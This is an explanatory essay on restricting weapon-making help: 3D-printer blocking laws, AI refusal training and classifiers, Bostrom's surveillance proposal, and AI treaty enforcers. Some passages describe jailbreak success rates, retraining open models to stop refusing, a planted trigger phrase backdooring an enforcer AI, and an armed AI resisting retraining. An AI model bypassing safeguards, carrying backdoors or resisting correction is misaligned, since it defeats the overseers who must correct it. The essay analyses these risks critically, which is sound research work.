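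Governor Gavin Newsom announced the final law in *Governor Newsom signs new bills to further prevent gun violence* (Governor of California, 2026). The law makes the sales ban depend on ASTM International, a private organisation that writes technical standards. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 2047*, the state must begin checking by July 2027 whether ASTM has published a standard showing that blocking is feasible. If it has, the state has two years to issue rules, and the ban starts a year after that. If ASTM published a standard in mid-2029 and the state took the full two years, sellers would not have to comply until mid-2032. If ASTM has published nothing by 1 July 2029, the state can stop checking.

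Washington legislators passed a bill that regulates what people do with 3D printers. It "centers around 'intent'", according to Fabbaloo's *HB 2320 Advances in Washington While Broader 3D Printer Control Bill Stalls*, and does not noticeably affect ordinary printing. Another bill would have required blocking software from July 2027, according to BillTrack50 (2026), but it failed.

### Can a printer recognise a gun?

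3D printing starts with a digital model of an object's shape. A program called a slicer divides the model into layers and turns them into instructions for moving the nozzle and releasing plastic. In an example from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, the instructions for a simple rectangular part run to 173,490 lines. A typical printer follows its instructions one by one and has no model of the finished object.

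Blocking software would have to work out an object's shape and compare it with a library of gun parts, for example by measuring its geometry and rejecting close matches. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, which develops this technology, says in ABC News' *Some people are making guns with 3D printers* (2026) that geometric search is "mature" and ready for this use. Bill Decker, who chairs the Association of 3D Printing, supports the laws but told the same reporter that "it's not going to work". He expects criminals to alter their designs or print elsewhere.

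They may both be right, because software could become good at finding exact copies of known designs and still fail against people who deliberately change them. Such software would stop a teenager who had downloaded a popular design, and cases like this do occur. In February 2026, police arrested a teenager in San Jose with two printers and 27 finished or nearly finished printed guns. The software would probably do much less against an organised gun-maker, especially once skilled designers had shared versions it did not recognise.

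A stricter filter would also block more harmless objects. Suppose, with invented figures, that the printers in one state run 10 million jobs a year, 1,000 of them for gun parts. If the software catches 90% of the gun parts and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the other jobs, it will block 900 gun parts and about 10,000 harmless objects. EFF expects film props, toys and decorative models to cause many of these mistakes. The June version of California's bill would have required standards for acceptable error rates, but the final law leaves the details to the state's Department of Justice.

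The cheapest printers have too little computing power to rebuild a shape from its instructions, so EFF expects manufacturers either to send every design to a remote computer for checking or to make printers accept files only from an approved slicer. Remote checking would expose private designs and fail wherever a user had to work offline. Requiring an approved slicer would prevent owners from choosing their own software, and their printers might stop working if the manufacturer went out of business. Both approaches would be hard to combine with open-source printers, whose owners can read and change the software.

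Open-source printers also give reason to doubt that the laws would achieve much. In *3D Printer Surveillance*, the security researcher Schneier (2026) compares the idea to the software locks that film and music companies use to prevent copying, and argues that both try to stop a general-purpose machine from doing one particular thing. Someone who controls the whole machine can usually remove such a lock. A DNA company's customer can't remove the screening, because the company does it on its own computers before shipping anything.

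The laws could face challenges in court too. The California Rifle & Pistol Association calls AB 2047 a de facto ban on most printers without the software, and argues that it raises problems under the constitutional right to bear arms. California Senate Judiciary Committee staff thought that objection weak, because the bill regulated the sale of machines. They were less certain about free speech, since courts have disagreed about when computer code counts as speech.

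### How AI companies block weapon questions

One of the two usual ways AI companies try to keep a model from helping with weapons is to train it to refuse. They show it many dangerous requests with suitable refusals, and reward it for refusing those requests while still answering harmless ones. The model learns to refuse without a list of banned sentences, but a user may find an unusual way of asking that the training did not cover.

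Companies therefore add classifiers, separate programs that sort text into categories. One classifier can check what a user writes, and another can check the model's answer as it appears and cut it off. Researchers at Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, tested this method in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025). They wrote rules describing allowed and forbidden subjects, had a language model generate thousands of examples, and trained classifiers on those examples.

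The researchers then tested Claude with 10,000 computer-generated attempts to trick it into giving dangerous answers. The attempts succeeded 86% of the time without classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers raised the share of harmless requests refused by only 0.38 percentage points, but they increased the computing power needed by about 24%. In a later public contest, four people still got past all eight levels.

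A low failure rate can still be too high if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 50 attempts would have an 89% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, and one good answer is seldom enough to make a weapon. Still, the risk from repeated attempts is why companies also look for suspicious patterns across conversations and suspend accounts. For the same reason, a DNA company that refuses an order benefits from recording who placed it.

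Nuclear weapons are especially difficult because much of the knowledge needed to recognise a dangerous question is secret. Anthropic worked on this with the US National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear stockpile. The agency supplied a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons, and Anthropic used it to create test conversations and train a classifier. This did not require officials to read users' conversations or Anthropic to see nuclear secrets.

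In *Developing Nuclear Safeguards for AI Through Public-Private Partnership* (2025), Anthropic reported that the classifier was 96% accurate in preliminary tests. It caught 94.8% of the weapons questions and wrongly flagged none of the harmless ones. That is a good result for a small artificial test, but it gives little indication of how many false alarms to expect among millions of users. A classifier that wrongly flags none of 200 harmless questions could plausibly still have a false alarm rate as high as 1.5%, or 15,000 in every million. In real use, Anthropic's classifier wrongly flagged some conversations about nuclear news from the Middle East. A second system that read groups of conversations together helped identify these as harmless.

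### How much help a chatbot gives a beginner

Refusals matter most if the answers would otherwise make a weapon easier to build. Hong and colleagues tested part of this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (February 2026). They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI models. Over several weeks in a real laboratory, the participants attempted tasks that represented steps in producing a virus.

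Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core set of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few successes, the trial could have detected only a large effect. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed about 13 or 14 for a clear difference.

The results for individual tasks leave more room for concern. The AI group did better on four of the five, including growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded compared with 55.3% of the other group. Across all the tasks combined, AI made success on a typical task an estimated 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range was 0.74 to 2.62 times, so AI might have made success slightly less likely or much more likely. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists within weeks. It did not test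 the much stronger models of late 2026, or how much AI helps people who already have laboratory skills.

Companies have become more cautious about newer models. In July 2025 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, took the precaution of treating one of its models as highly capable in biology. In *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (September 2026), Anthropic treated that model as having reached the lower of its two risk thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, which covers existing weapons. In November it judged that a stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not reached the higher threshold, which covers novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), but doubted that such tests would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

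The company that makes these judgements also sells the model, and if it finds a higher risk, it could have to add expensive safeguards or delay a release. A DNA company has a similar conflict when it decides whether to refuse a paying customer, but it can usually judge an order by comparing it with known sequences. An AI company has to predict what thousands of people might do with a model's help.

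### When refusal has the best chance

Refusal works best when there are few suppliers, dangerous requests are easy to recognise and the buyer has no easy substitute. DNA synthesis comes closest to meeting all three conditions.

| Condition | Synthetic DNA | Printed guns | Chatbot answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Mostly, as making long DNA takes specialised equipment | No, as over 3 million printers are in use worldwide | For the strongest models, but many weaker ones are free to download |
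| Recognisable request | Usually, though some altered sequences are hard to judge | For known designs, but gun parts can resemble other objects | Sometimes, but weapons questions overlap with medicine and energy |
| No easy substitute | For most people, if every supplier screens | No, as people can use older printers, metalworking tools or ordinary guns | For detailed expert help, but not for facts in textbooks |

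Printed guns meet the conditions least well. American civilians own about 434 million guns by some estimates, so a person who cannot print one can get one another way. A printed gun mainly lets its owner avoid a background check and a serial number. Blocking gun printing might still prevent some impulsive crimes, but it would have little effect on the total supply of guns.

If people could make DNA at home, controlling it could become more like controlling guns. Laboratories can already buy benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA without an outside supplier. The 2024 American framework covered companies that sell these machines as well as those that sell DNA. A synthesiser could check each sequence with a screening service before making it, but its owner might try to disable the check, as a 3D printer's owner might. For now, synthesisers are far less common than 3D printers, and turning short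 pieces of DNA into a working virus takes skill. Governments therefore still have time to set rules before many unscreened machines are in use.

Openly available AI models have already weakened control over which requests AI will answer. A company that runs a model on its own computers can add classifiers and suspend users. If it publishes the model for download, it can do neither, and others can retrain the model to stop refusing. Open models usually trail the best closed ones by some months, so the safeguards on a closed model may only delay access to a dangerous ability. That delay is still useful if laboratories and health agencies use it to prepare.

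One response is to keep dangerous knowledge out of an open model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues removed documents about biological threats from models' training data. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of later training on such material. But they could still use dangerous information that a user supplied. They were also small, and a much stronger model might work out some of the missing knowledge by itself.

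When a person needs several kinds of help, even imperfect refusals can combine to lower their chance of success. Suppose someone has a 20% chance of getting dangerous DNA and a 30% chance of getting useful instructions from a chatbot, and needs both. If the two are independent, the chance of getting both is 6%. A freely available model that always answered would raise the chance to 20%. DNA screening would then matter more, because it would be the only one of the two barriers left.

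### Who writes the forbidden list

The US government maintains a list of dangerous germs and toxins, which DNA companies use together with wider databases of their own. New York's law lets a state agency build a library of gun designs, including scans of guns that police have seized. The agency can share the library with printer manufacturers and software developers but must keep it from anyone else. AI companies write most of their own rules on dangerous subjects, although the nuclear classifier depended on officials to say what was dangerous.

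Secrecy makes sense for a library of working gun designs or a list of signs of nuclear weapons work, since either could help the people it is meant to stop. But secrecy also makes mistakes harder to challenge. A customer whose DNA order is refused can explain its purpose to the company's staff, while someone whose printer rejects a harmless part might get only an on-screen message, unless the law required a way to appeal.

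EFF also worries that governments or companies could extend the list. Printers that compare every design with a library of guns could also compare it with copyrighted objects or political symbols. New York's law covers only guns and their parts, so officials would need new legislation to require this. But once every printer had the software, adding a category would take much less work than building the first one.

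Governments can also exempt themselves. The June version of California's bill would have excluded printers made exclusively for government agencies to produce police or military firearms. A state that wanted biological weapons could avoid refusals even more easily, by building its own DNA synthesisers and training its own AI models. Such refusals therefore restrain individuals and small groups far more than they restrain the governments that sign arms treaties.

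## Nick Bostrom's proposal for surveillance of everyone

If people could make a weapon from things they already own, suppliers could not stop them by withholding parts. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at the University of Oxford, argued that a civilisation might have to watch everyone all the time to survive the discovery of such a weapon. He sketched a system of worn cameras and AI that could do this.

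Bostrom argues that if certain technologies are possible, people could survive them only with far stronger policing and global governance than exist today. He considers this a reason to strengthen both, but offers "no judgment" on whether it outweighs the dangers, several of which he describes.

### If nuclear bombs had been easy to make

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction, which makes atomic bombs possible. Such bombs turned out to need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Bostrom imagines that Szilard had instead found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and two sheets of glass.

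Szilard could persuade other physicists to keep quiet only by telling them why, which would spread the secret. If the American government closed every physics department, students would guess the reason, and foreign scientists would make the discovery themselves. After the first cities burned, governments could confiscate glass and batteries, but some people would hide theirs. In the better of Bostrom's two outcomes, people flee the cities and live with police raids and paid informers. In the worse one, societies split into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons.

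Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one. Stated more exactly, continued technological development will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By this Bostrom means a world with three features:

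- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that almost everyone wants banned.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom calls these few the "apocalyptic residual".

Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world GDP of more than half that lasts over a decade. Bostrom considers it an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false.

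### Which dangers surveillance could address

| Type | What goes wrong | Bostrom's example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals or small groups can cause mass destruction | Easily made nuclear bombs |
| 2a | Powerful states have strong incentives to cause mass destruction | A nuclear first strike that leaves the victim unable to retaliate |
| 2b | Very many people each gain from a slightly harmful act | Global warming several times worse than the real one |
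| 0 | People use a technology without knowing how dangerous it is | A physics experiment that destroys the planet |

Surveillance of individuals is mainly a response to Type 1. A weapon can be of this type because it is very easy to make or because it is very destructive. Most cities would probably survive if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build one small nuclear bomb, but civilisation probably would not last more than a few years if the same five people could make a germ that killed billions.

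Other remedies do little against such a weapon. Punishment does not deter people who are willing to die. Halving the number of would-be destroyers would also help little, because nobody knows how deadly a new weapon would be. Bostrom treats it as roughly equally likely that one person could kill a million people, ten million, and so on up to everyone. That range spans about four factors of ten. Halving the number of attackers has the same effect as halving the weapon's deadliness, which is a shift of about 0.3 of a factor of ten. It would therefore prevent devastation in about 0.3/4, or 7.5%, of cases, in line with Bostrom's estimate of 5–10%.

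Surveillance helps much less with Type 2a, which includes Fearon's first-strike problem, because a government that watches all its citizens can still use its own weapons. Bostrom thinks domestic surveillance might even make wars between states worse, since the bloodiest ones have depended on governments that were good at taxing and conscripting people. He therefore pairs surveillance with a global authority strong enough to make states disarm and accept inspection. Stopping some Type 1 weapons would require both, because somebody could build the weapon in a single state that refused to monitor its people.

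### How the worn cameras would work

In Bostrom's imagined system, everybody wears a device around the neck. Its cameras and microphones point in all directions, and it continuously uploads encrypted video and sound. AI software uses hand movements, nearby objects and other clues to work out what the wearer is doing.

If the software detects something suspicious, it sends the feed to a monitoring station that is staffed day and night. An officer there watches and listens, and can ask the wearer for an explanation or a better view. The officer can also send an inspector, a police rapid response unit or a drone. Police may arrest a wearer who keeps refusing to stop.

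People may take the device off only where other sensors cover them, as they do in most buildings and vehicles. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces until investigators need to see them. Both AI and people monitor the officers for abuse. Bostrom calls the device a "freedom tag", an Orwellian name meant to remind readers of the other ways a government could use it.

Software would monitor people, officers would decide how to respond, and police would act on those decisions, perhaps all within minutes. That might be fast enough to stop someone who needed an afternoon to assemble a bomb, but not someone who needed two minutes. Bostrom notes that success also depends on whether the preparations are visible on camera and distinguishable from lawful activity.

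Bostrom calculates that if monitoring one person cost about $140 a year, monitoring everyone would cost less than 1% of world GDP. For 8 billion people, that is $1.12 trillion a year. He thinks falling costs for cameras, data and computing might make the $140 price possible, but it is not an estimate of what the system would cost to build now. He adds that if the system worked as intended, it might pay for itself by reducing spending on police, courts and prisons.

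An existing contract suggests that the software, at least, could be affordable. Public schools in Baltimore County, Maryland, are paying $2.6 million over three years for Omnilert, an AI program that looks for guns in images from 9,500 school cameras, according to The Baltimore Banner. That is about $91 per camera per year. But Omnilert looks for a familiar type of object, while Bostrom's software would have to recognise preparations for a weapon that might never have existed before.

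### Ten thousand alerts for every plotter

Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon whatever the punishment, which would mean over 8,000 people worldwide. If 800 of them were plotting at a given time, a detector that catches 99% of plotters and wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent people would find 792 plotters but also flag about 8 million innocent people. Only about one alert in 10,000 would identify a plotter.

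The other eight plotters would go unnoticed. If each could destroy a city, the world would lose eight cities despite the surveillance. Real plotters would also study the detector and try to look harmless, so its 99% success rate might not last.

A second check can remove most of the false alarms if it is independent, meaning a mistake in the first check does not make one in the second more likely. In the table, every check has the same assumed error rates, except in the third row, where the second check repeats a tenth of the first one's false alarms.

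| Checks a person must fail | Plotters flagged | Innocent people flagged | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 792 | 8 million | 1 in 10,000 |
| Two, independent | 784 | 8,000 | 1 in 11 |
| Two, partly sharing mistakes | 784 | 800,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Three, independent | 776 | 8 | 99 in 100 |

Bostrom suggests that after several cities had been destroyed, the public might accept jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Two independent checks would flag about ten innocent people per plotter, but that number would rise to about a thousand if the second check repeated a tenth of the first one's mistakes.

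These figures are for screening everyone once. If the same error rate applied every day, there would be 8 million false alerts a day, and an innocent person would have a 31% chance of triggering at least one in a year. Reviewing the alerts at ten minutes each would take about 167,000 officers working eight-hour shifts every day. A world that could spend $1.12 trillion on the system could afford the officers, but people would also have to accept constant interruptions and a risk of violence whenever police responded to a false alert.

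This happened on a small scale at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County in October 2025. Omnilert flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old who had been eating crisps outside after football practice. The company's reviewers, who served as a second check, looked at the same image and also thought it showed a gun, The Baltimore Banner reported. A company spokesperson said it still looked like a gun to most people even after they knew it was not one.

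School safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it within two minutes. The principal had opened the alert but missed the cancellation, and reported it to a police officer assigned to the school. Police arrived 19 minutes after the alert, pointed guns at Allen, made him kneel and handcuffed him, as Tsui and Sottile recount in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. The third check had worked, but not everyone who could act on the first check learned its result.

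Bostrom mentions another possible check: 100 randomly chosen citizens watch an anonymized version of the feed, and the authorities see it only if at least ten vote to investigate. If each citizen independently had a 2% chance of wrongly voting yes, the chance of ten or more such votes would be below 1 in 10,000. But if something harmless looked like a gun to half the population, at least ten votes would be almost certain. The citizens might also miss real danger, since few people can tell a weapon-maker's laboratory work from a vaccine researcher's.

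### Are there better ways to survive?

Very few people want to kill millions, and so far none of them has devastated civilisation. Critics reasonably ask whether such a small group justifies watching everyone else. Bostrom replies that among billions of people, even a very rare motive will occur somewhere, and that both al-Qaeda and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo tried to obtain nuclear and biological weapons. The rarity of such people is reassuring while weapons are hard to make, but much less so if a single person could kill billions.

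Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that totalitarian rule creates some would-be destroyers, and that expanded surveillance could radicalise more people even if its designers meant well. His example is Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem* who turns against humanity after Red Guards kill her father. A novel is weak evidence of how often this would happen. Still, if surveillance doubled the number of plotters and stopped only half of them, as many would remain at large as before, whereas if it stopped 99%, it would be well worth having for this purpose despite the doubling.

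A more serious problem is that whoever controlled the system would have enormous power. In the past, watching a whole population took a lot of labour, which limited what a government could do. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that AI dramatically reduces the labour needed and can help governments act against opponents before they organise. Bostrom warns that despotic regimes could use such systems to prevent rebellion, and that an intolerant majority could leave people with unpopular beliefs nowhere to hide. If the wrong group captured a world government, it might never allow anyone to try an alternative. This would be lock-in, in which a rule or ruler cannot be changed for a very long time.

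Bostrom considers building the system in advance but leaving it mostly unused, because a dangerous discovery might give only hours or days of warning. He acknowledges that this would risk "turnkey totalitarianism", since a later government could switch it on. He replies that building the system carefully in calm times might prevent a worse one from being built during a crisis, and that some added risk of tyranny might be worth accepting.

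Whether surveillance would be worth accepting depends on how likely the hypothesis is to be true. Suppose surveillance would cut the chance of devastation from 10% to 1% but add a 5% chance of permanent tyranny. It would then be worthwhile only if tyranny were less than 1.8 times as bad as devastation. If surveillance instead cut the chance of devastation from 2% to 0.2%, with the same added risk of tyranny, tyranny would have to be less than 0.36 times as bad. Nobody has reliable figures for any of these risks, so the calculation cannot justify building the system now.

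Better defences might make surveillance unnecessary. Cheap vaccines and protective masks could limit the harm from an engineered germ without anyone watching people at home. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, points out that the danger of a technology depends on what else exists. Fire is much less dangerous where there are fire-resistant materials and firefighters. Bostrom also wants researchers to speed up protective technology and slow down the most dangerous kinds, but he doubts that this would be enough if attack remained easier than defence in the long run.

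Part of this disagreement is about definitions. If a vaccine could arrive in time to prevent devastation, the germ would not be a Type 1 vulnerability in Bostrom's sense. The practical question, which nobody can answer, is how many future weapons would leave no time for a defence.

Ćirković proposes mapping possible technologies in advance so that governments could spot the dangerous ones and steer research away from them. The map would have to be extremely detailed, and it could also help the people it was meant to stop. Nielsen observes that just knowing a catastrophic technology is possible may be almost enough for someone to create it.

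Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures, such as background checks for some laboratory staff, tracking of key biological equipment, and better protection for whistleblowers. These leave gaps, but they are much easier to reverse than a requirement that everyone wear a camera around their neck.

### From foreign spies to American protesters

Surveillance can also spread to uses that nobody approved at the start, which researchers call function creep. *Evaluating the Contextual Integrity of False Positives in Algorithmic Travel Surveillance* (2025) warns of this in the European Union's automated screening of airline booking records, which covers millions of people, most of whom don't know about it.

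Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant, and they unavoidably collect many Americans' messages too. The FBI may search this material only when it reasonably expects to find foreign intelligence or evidence of a crime. But the government found more than 278,000 FBI searches that broke the rules, according to a case summary by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. The surveillance court discussed these searches in an April 2022 opinion, which the US intelligence director's office published a year later in *Release of Two FISC Decisions Authorizing Novel Intelligence Collection* (2023).

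*Unsealed Surveillance Court Document Reveals 702 Misuse* (McBrien, 2023) reports that the FBI improperly searched for crime victims, suspects in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, and people arrested at protests over the police killing of George Floyd. *FBI misused surveillance tool on Jan. 6 suspects, BLM arrestees and others* (Anchorage Daily News, 2023) reports that one analyst searched for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign, saying that the campaign was a target of foreign influence. For one set of improper searches, the court noted that nobody went on to read unfiltered messages. The total therefore does not show how many people had their privacy seriously violated, but it shows that legal limits on what searches could be used for did not prevent searches for other purposes.

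In 2024 Congress required the FBI to record its reasons for searching surveillance data for Americans and get approval first, and told the Justice Department to audit the searches. That August, the department's overseers learned that the FBI was using a "filtering" tool whose searches nobody counted or audited. The Brennan Center, which campaigns for a warrant requirement, says in *FISA Section 702* (2026) that the true number of searches in 2024 is probably unknowable. It also cites press reports that the FBI kept using a similar tool after the department shut down the first.

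Outsiders know about the 278,000 searches because the FBI's system logged them and government lawyers reviewed the logs. Reviewers could not have found searches that left no record. Bostrom's system would also have overseers, but they would be guarding recordings from inside people's homes, and a government would have far more to gain by evading them.

### Limiting what the watchers see

A less intrusive tag could analyse the video on the device itself and delete it within seconds unless the footage matched a sign of weapon-making. If there was a match, the tag would send only the relevant clip, without a name. Bostrom suggests a related approach, "structured transparency", in which several independent bodies must consent before the system can operate, and each official sees only the information needed for a particular decision.

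For example, five bodies could each hold part of a digital key, and identifying a wearer could require any three of the parts. If a would-be tyrant had a 10% chance of capturing each body independently, the chance of capturing at least three would be about 0.9%. If one president appointed the heads of all five, that protection could disappear. Requiring three approvals would also slow the response to a real attack.

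Some narrow searches can already protect privacy in this way. Computer scientists have devised a method that lets police find which phones were near several crime scenes. It compares encrypted lists from phone masts and reveals only the numbers that appear on all of them. This works because the search has an exact criterion. Deciding whether somebody is making a weapon takes judgement, so the tag's software would send some innocent people's clips however well the encryption worked.

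Nielsen proposes a research programme on "provably beneficial surveillance", which would suppress catastrophic risks while leaving people at least as free as they are today. By "provably" he means with very strong guarantees, since mathematics alone cannot prove how a system will behave in the real world. Most surveillance systems have had little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among groups with different motives. Nielsen finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious improvements to try. American experience suggests that oversight can uncover abuse, but also that an agency may find a way to evade scrutiny.

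Another way to limit surveillance would be to put tags only on people already under suspicion, a partial version that Bostrom mentions. Suppose a list of 1 million people included 400 of the 800 plotters. With the same error rates, the detector would flag 396 plotters and about 1,000 innocent people, so more than one alert in four would be real. But the other 400 plotters would go unwatched, and whoever compiled the list could add political opponents.

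Outside experts could check some of a government's promises. They could read the software, stage harmless and suspicious activities to measure its errors, and compare the number of clips it sent with the number that officials reported. They would find it much harder to confirm that officials had deleted every copy of a recording. If the list of weapon signs was secret, the experts would also need access to it to check that nobody had added signs of political protest.

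They could open a random sample of tags to look for tampering. If someone had altered 1% of all tags, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered tag. But a government that wanted to spy on its critics might alter only 1,000 of the world's 8 billion tags, and then even a sample of a million would have just a 12% chance of including one. Journalists and opposition politicians could ask for tests of their own tags, but only if somebody outside the government had the tools and the legal right to open them.

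## Proposals for an AI that holds force and enforces treaties

Bostrom paired surveillance of individuals with a global authority strong enough to make states disarm, but rival states have never trusted any institution with that much power. Some people who study AI think a machine could serve as that authority. Rivals would agree on rules, then hand their most dangerous weapons, or the power to stop such weapons, to an AI that follows those rules. Besides detecting violations, as the cameras in Iran's nuclear plants do, this AI would judge them and act on them.

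The idea is speculative, and current AI models do not follow rules reliably enough for it. But it is the most direct answer to the problem of Fearon's gunslingers, who had no one to enforce an agreement between them.

### Why rivals might want a shared enforcer

The argument starts from Fearon's observation that war destroys things the two sides could have shared. Suppose two states dispute something worth 1, the stronger one has a 90% chance of winning a war, and war would do 0.1 worth of damage to each. The stronger state can expect 0.8 from fighting, and the weaker one nothing. A settlement that gives them 0.85 and 0.15 leaves both better off, so even a state that is very likely to win has a reason to negotiate. Rivals that could safely cut their armies would also spend less on them.

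States often fail to reach such settlements because of the commitment problem. They also hide their weaknesses and exaggerate their strengths, which makes it hard to find terms that both sides prefer to war. A shared enforcer could punish whichever side broke the agreement. It could also examine each side's military secrets and report only what the other needed to know, as would the neutral monitor Coe and Vaynman suggested.

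Governments have occasionally created an enforcer above themselves, but the precedents offer limited encouragement. The American states gave a federal government control of military force, and when eleven of them tried to leave in 1860 and 1861, it brought them back by winning a civil war. The European Union has no army, so although its members accept many of its decisions as binding, they have never had to trust it with one.

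Some disputes are over things that nobody can divide, such as a holy city that two states each want to rule alone. They could draw lots, with odds that reflect their military strength. If each state values the city at 1 and loses 0.1 by fighting, a state with a 70% chance of winning can expect 0.6 from war and 0.7 from the draw. But the loser of the draw would want to break the deal, so this method also depends on an enforcer. It would fail between governments that want to see each other suffer, because they would not count the other side's losses as a waste.

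*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a paper on how long institutions run by AI could last, makes a similar case. Governments with different values could jointly design AI systems that represent a compromise between those values, then give the systems enough military power to enforce it. Human officials would be harder to rely on, because they also care about their own survival and status. If developers could give an AI whatever goals they chose, they could build one whose main goal was to uphold the treaty.

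### How rivals could build an AI they both trust

Each government would need to know that the enforcer did not secretly serve the other. One method is for the two countries to train it together, with engineers from both agreeing on the data, code and rules and supervising the training computers. A saboteur might still slip in a few examples that taught the enforcer to ignore any report containing a certain phrase. It would then pass its tests and work as intended until somebody used the phrase.

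The two governments could also inspect each other's AI weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Unlike human intentions, weights stay the same unless somebody alters them, so inspecting them could in principle also show what a system would do later. But researchers cannot yet predict a model's behaviour in every situation from its weights.

Joint custody is meant to prevent later changes to the enforcer. Guards from both countries could watch the computers, and each government could hold half of a digital key, so that neither could copy, retrain or run the enforcer alone. But a government that withheld its half could block an urgent repair. The government hosting the computers could also seize them, as the consultants of 1946 feared would happen with nuclear plants.

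Every check needs checking in turn, since somebody could tamper with the software that inspects the weights or the chips that run it. Supporters reply that rivals do not need certainty. Suppose a peaceful division gives each side 0.5, while a war between equals is worth 0.4 to each after its costs. If *r* is the chance that the other side has secretly captured the enforcer and will take everything, joining is better than war when

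0.5(1 − *r*) > 0.4

which means that *r* must be below 20%. A government that expected only 0.1 from war could accept a risk of up to 80%.

However, countries can usually maintain an armed peace instead of going to war. The United States and Russia have done so for decades, which is expensive and dangerous but much better than fighting. If armed peace is worth 0.45 to each side, *r* has to be below 10%. The proposal is therefore most attractive to governments that already believe war or defeat is close.

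Few leaders today would hand their arsenal to an AI. Supporters of the idea expect this to change as AI takes over more of the economy and the armed forces, because relying on it for critical work could make leaders more willing to trust it. But a president who trusts an AI built at home might not trust one built jointly with an enemy. The AI that recommends the treaty might also gain power from it, so a careful leader would want advice from other sources.

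### War before agreement

Building and testing an enforcer would take years, and the danger of war might grow faster than trust in the machine. Political scientists use the term "Thucydides Trap" for the risk of war when a rising power threatens to overtake an established one. *How US and China can nimbly escape the Thucydides Trap* (Wang, 2026) reports that China's leader, Xi Jinping, said on a visit to Washington in September 2026 that the trap "can be overcome". AI could make the trap harder to escape by shifting power in months instead of decades.

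Suppose a state has a 50% chance of winning a war today but expects only a 20% chance next year, because its rival is about to deploy much better AI. If the prize is worth 1 and each side loses 0.1 by fighting, war now is worth 0.4 to the state. Next year the rival would concede at most 0.3, since it could get 0.7 by fighting. Unless the state can trust a promise of at least 0.4, it prefers to attack now. An enforcer could guarantee that share, but only if it were ready within the year.

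Supporters accept that faster change makes promises harder to believe, but they answer that higher stakes also put more pressure on leaders to negotiate, and that small agreements could lead to larger ones. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) similarly suggests that severe threats can produce quick cooperation, even between rivals, as the Cuban Missile Crisis did. But the partial test ban that followed in 1963 did not require either side to give up any bombs. This history suggests that a narrow escape may be enough to produce a small first agreement, but it is weaker evidence that governments would hand over their arsenals before the next crisis.

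The handover would also be dangerous. A shared enforcer could take the last weapons from both sides at the same moment, which would remove the 1946 dispute over who should disarm first. But each government would have to believe that the other had declared all its bombs. If one state hid ten, the other would already have disarmed, and only the enforcer would be left to oppose it.

### Armed forces that refuse illegal orders

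Even without a treaty, governments may soon have to decide whom armed machines should obey. In an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, the researcher Carl Shulman imagined a world with thousands or millions of robots per person. In that world, an army without AI would be so weak that banning military AI would amount to disarmament. He hopes for general disarmament, but says that any such restriction, like a ban on nuclear weapons, needs a system that stops attempts to break it.

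If governments automate their forces, a coup's success would depend on the machines' loyalties. Coups today need the cooperation of many people, any of whom can refuse. If a plot needs 20 commanders and each independently has a 20% chance of refusing, the chance that none refuses is 0.8²⁰, or about 1%. If copies of one AI model replace all 20, they will probably make the same decision, so the plot has about an 80% chance of success. Rob Wiblin, the interviewer, pointed out that forces would be extremely unstable if they always followed instructions and all took them from the same general.

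Shulman therefore wants automated forces to refuse illegal orders, as the law already requires of soldiers. They would also have to resist illegal attempts to reprogram them. Otherwise, a leader whose order they refused could repeat it after having engineers remove their ability to refuse.

That second requirement is much riskier than the first. Developers normally shut down or retrain a faulty AI. An armed AI that resists illegal retraining has to decide which retraining is legal, and if it gets this wrong, it may fight the people trying to repair it. Wrongly refusing an order does less damage, because the machine only stays idle.

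Shulman proposes settling the rules in advance and with broad consent. Rival parties would jointly audit the AI, explore how it behaved under different principles, and approve its motives by a large supermajority. Shulman compares this to election supervision, where both American parties have representatives because neither would trust a referee from the other. Courts would also need to rule on suspected violations very quickly.

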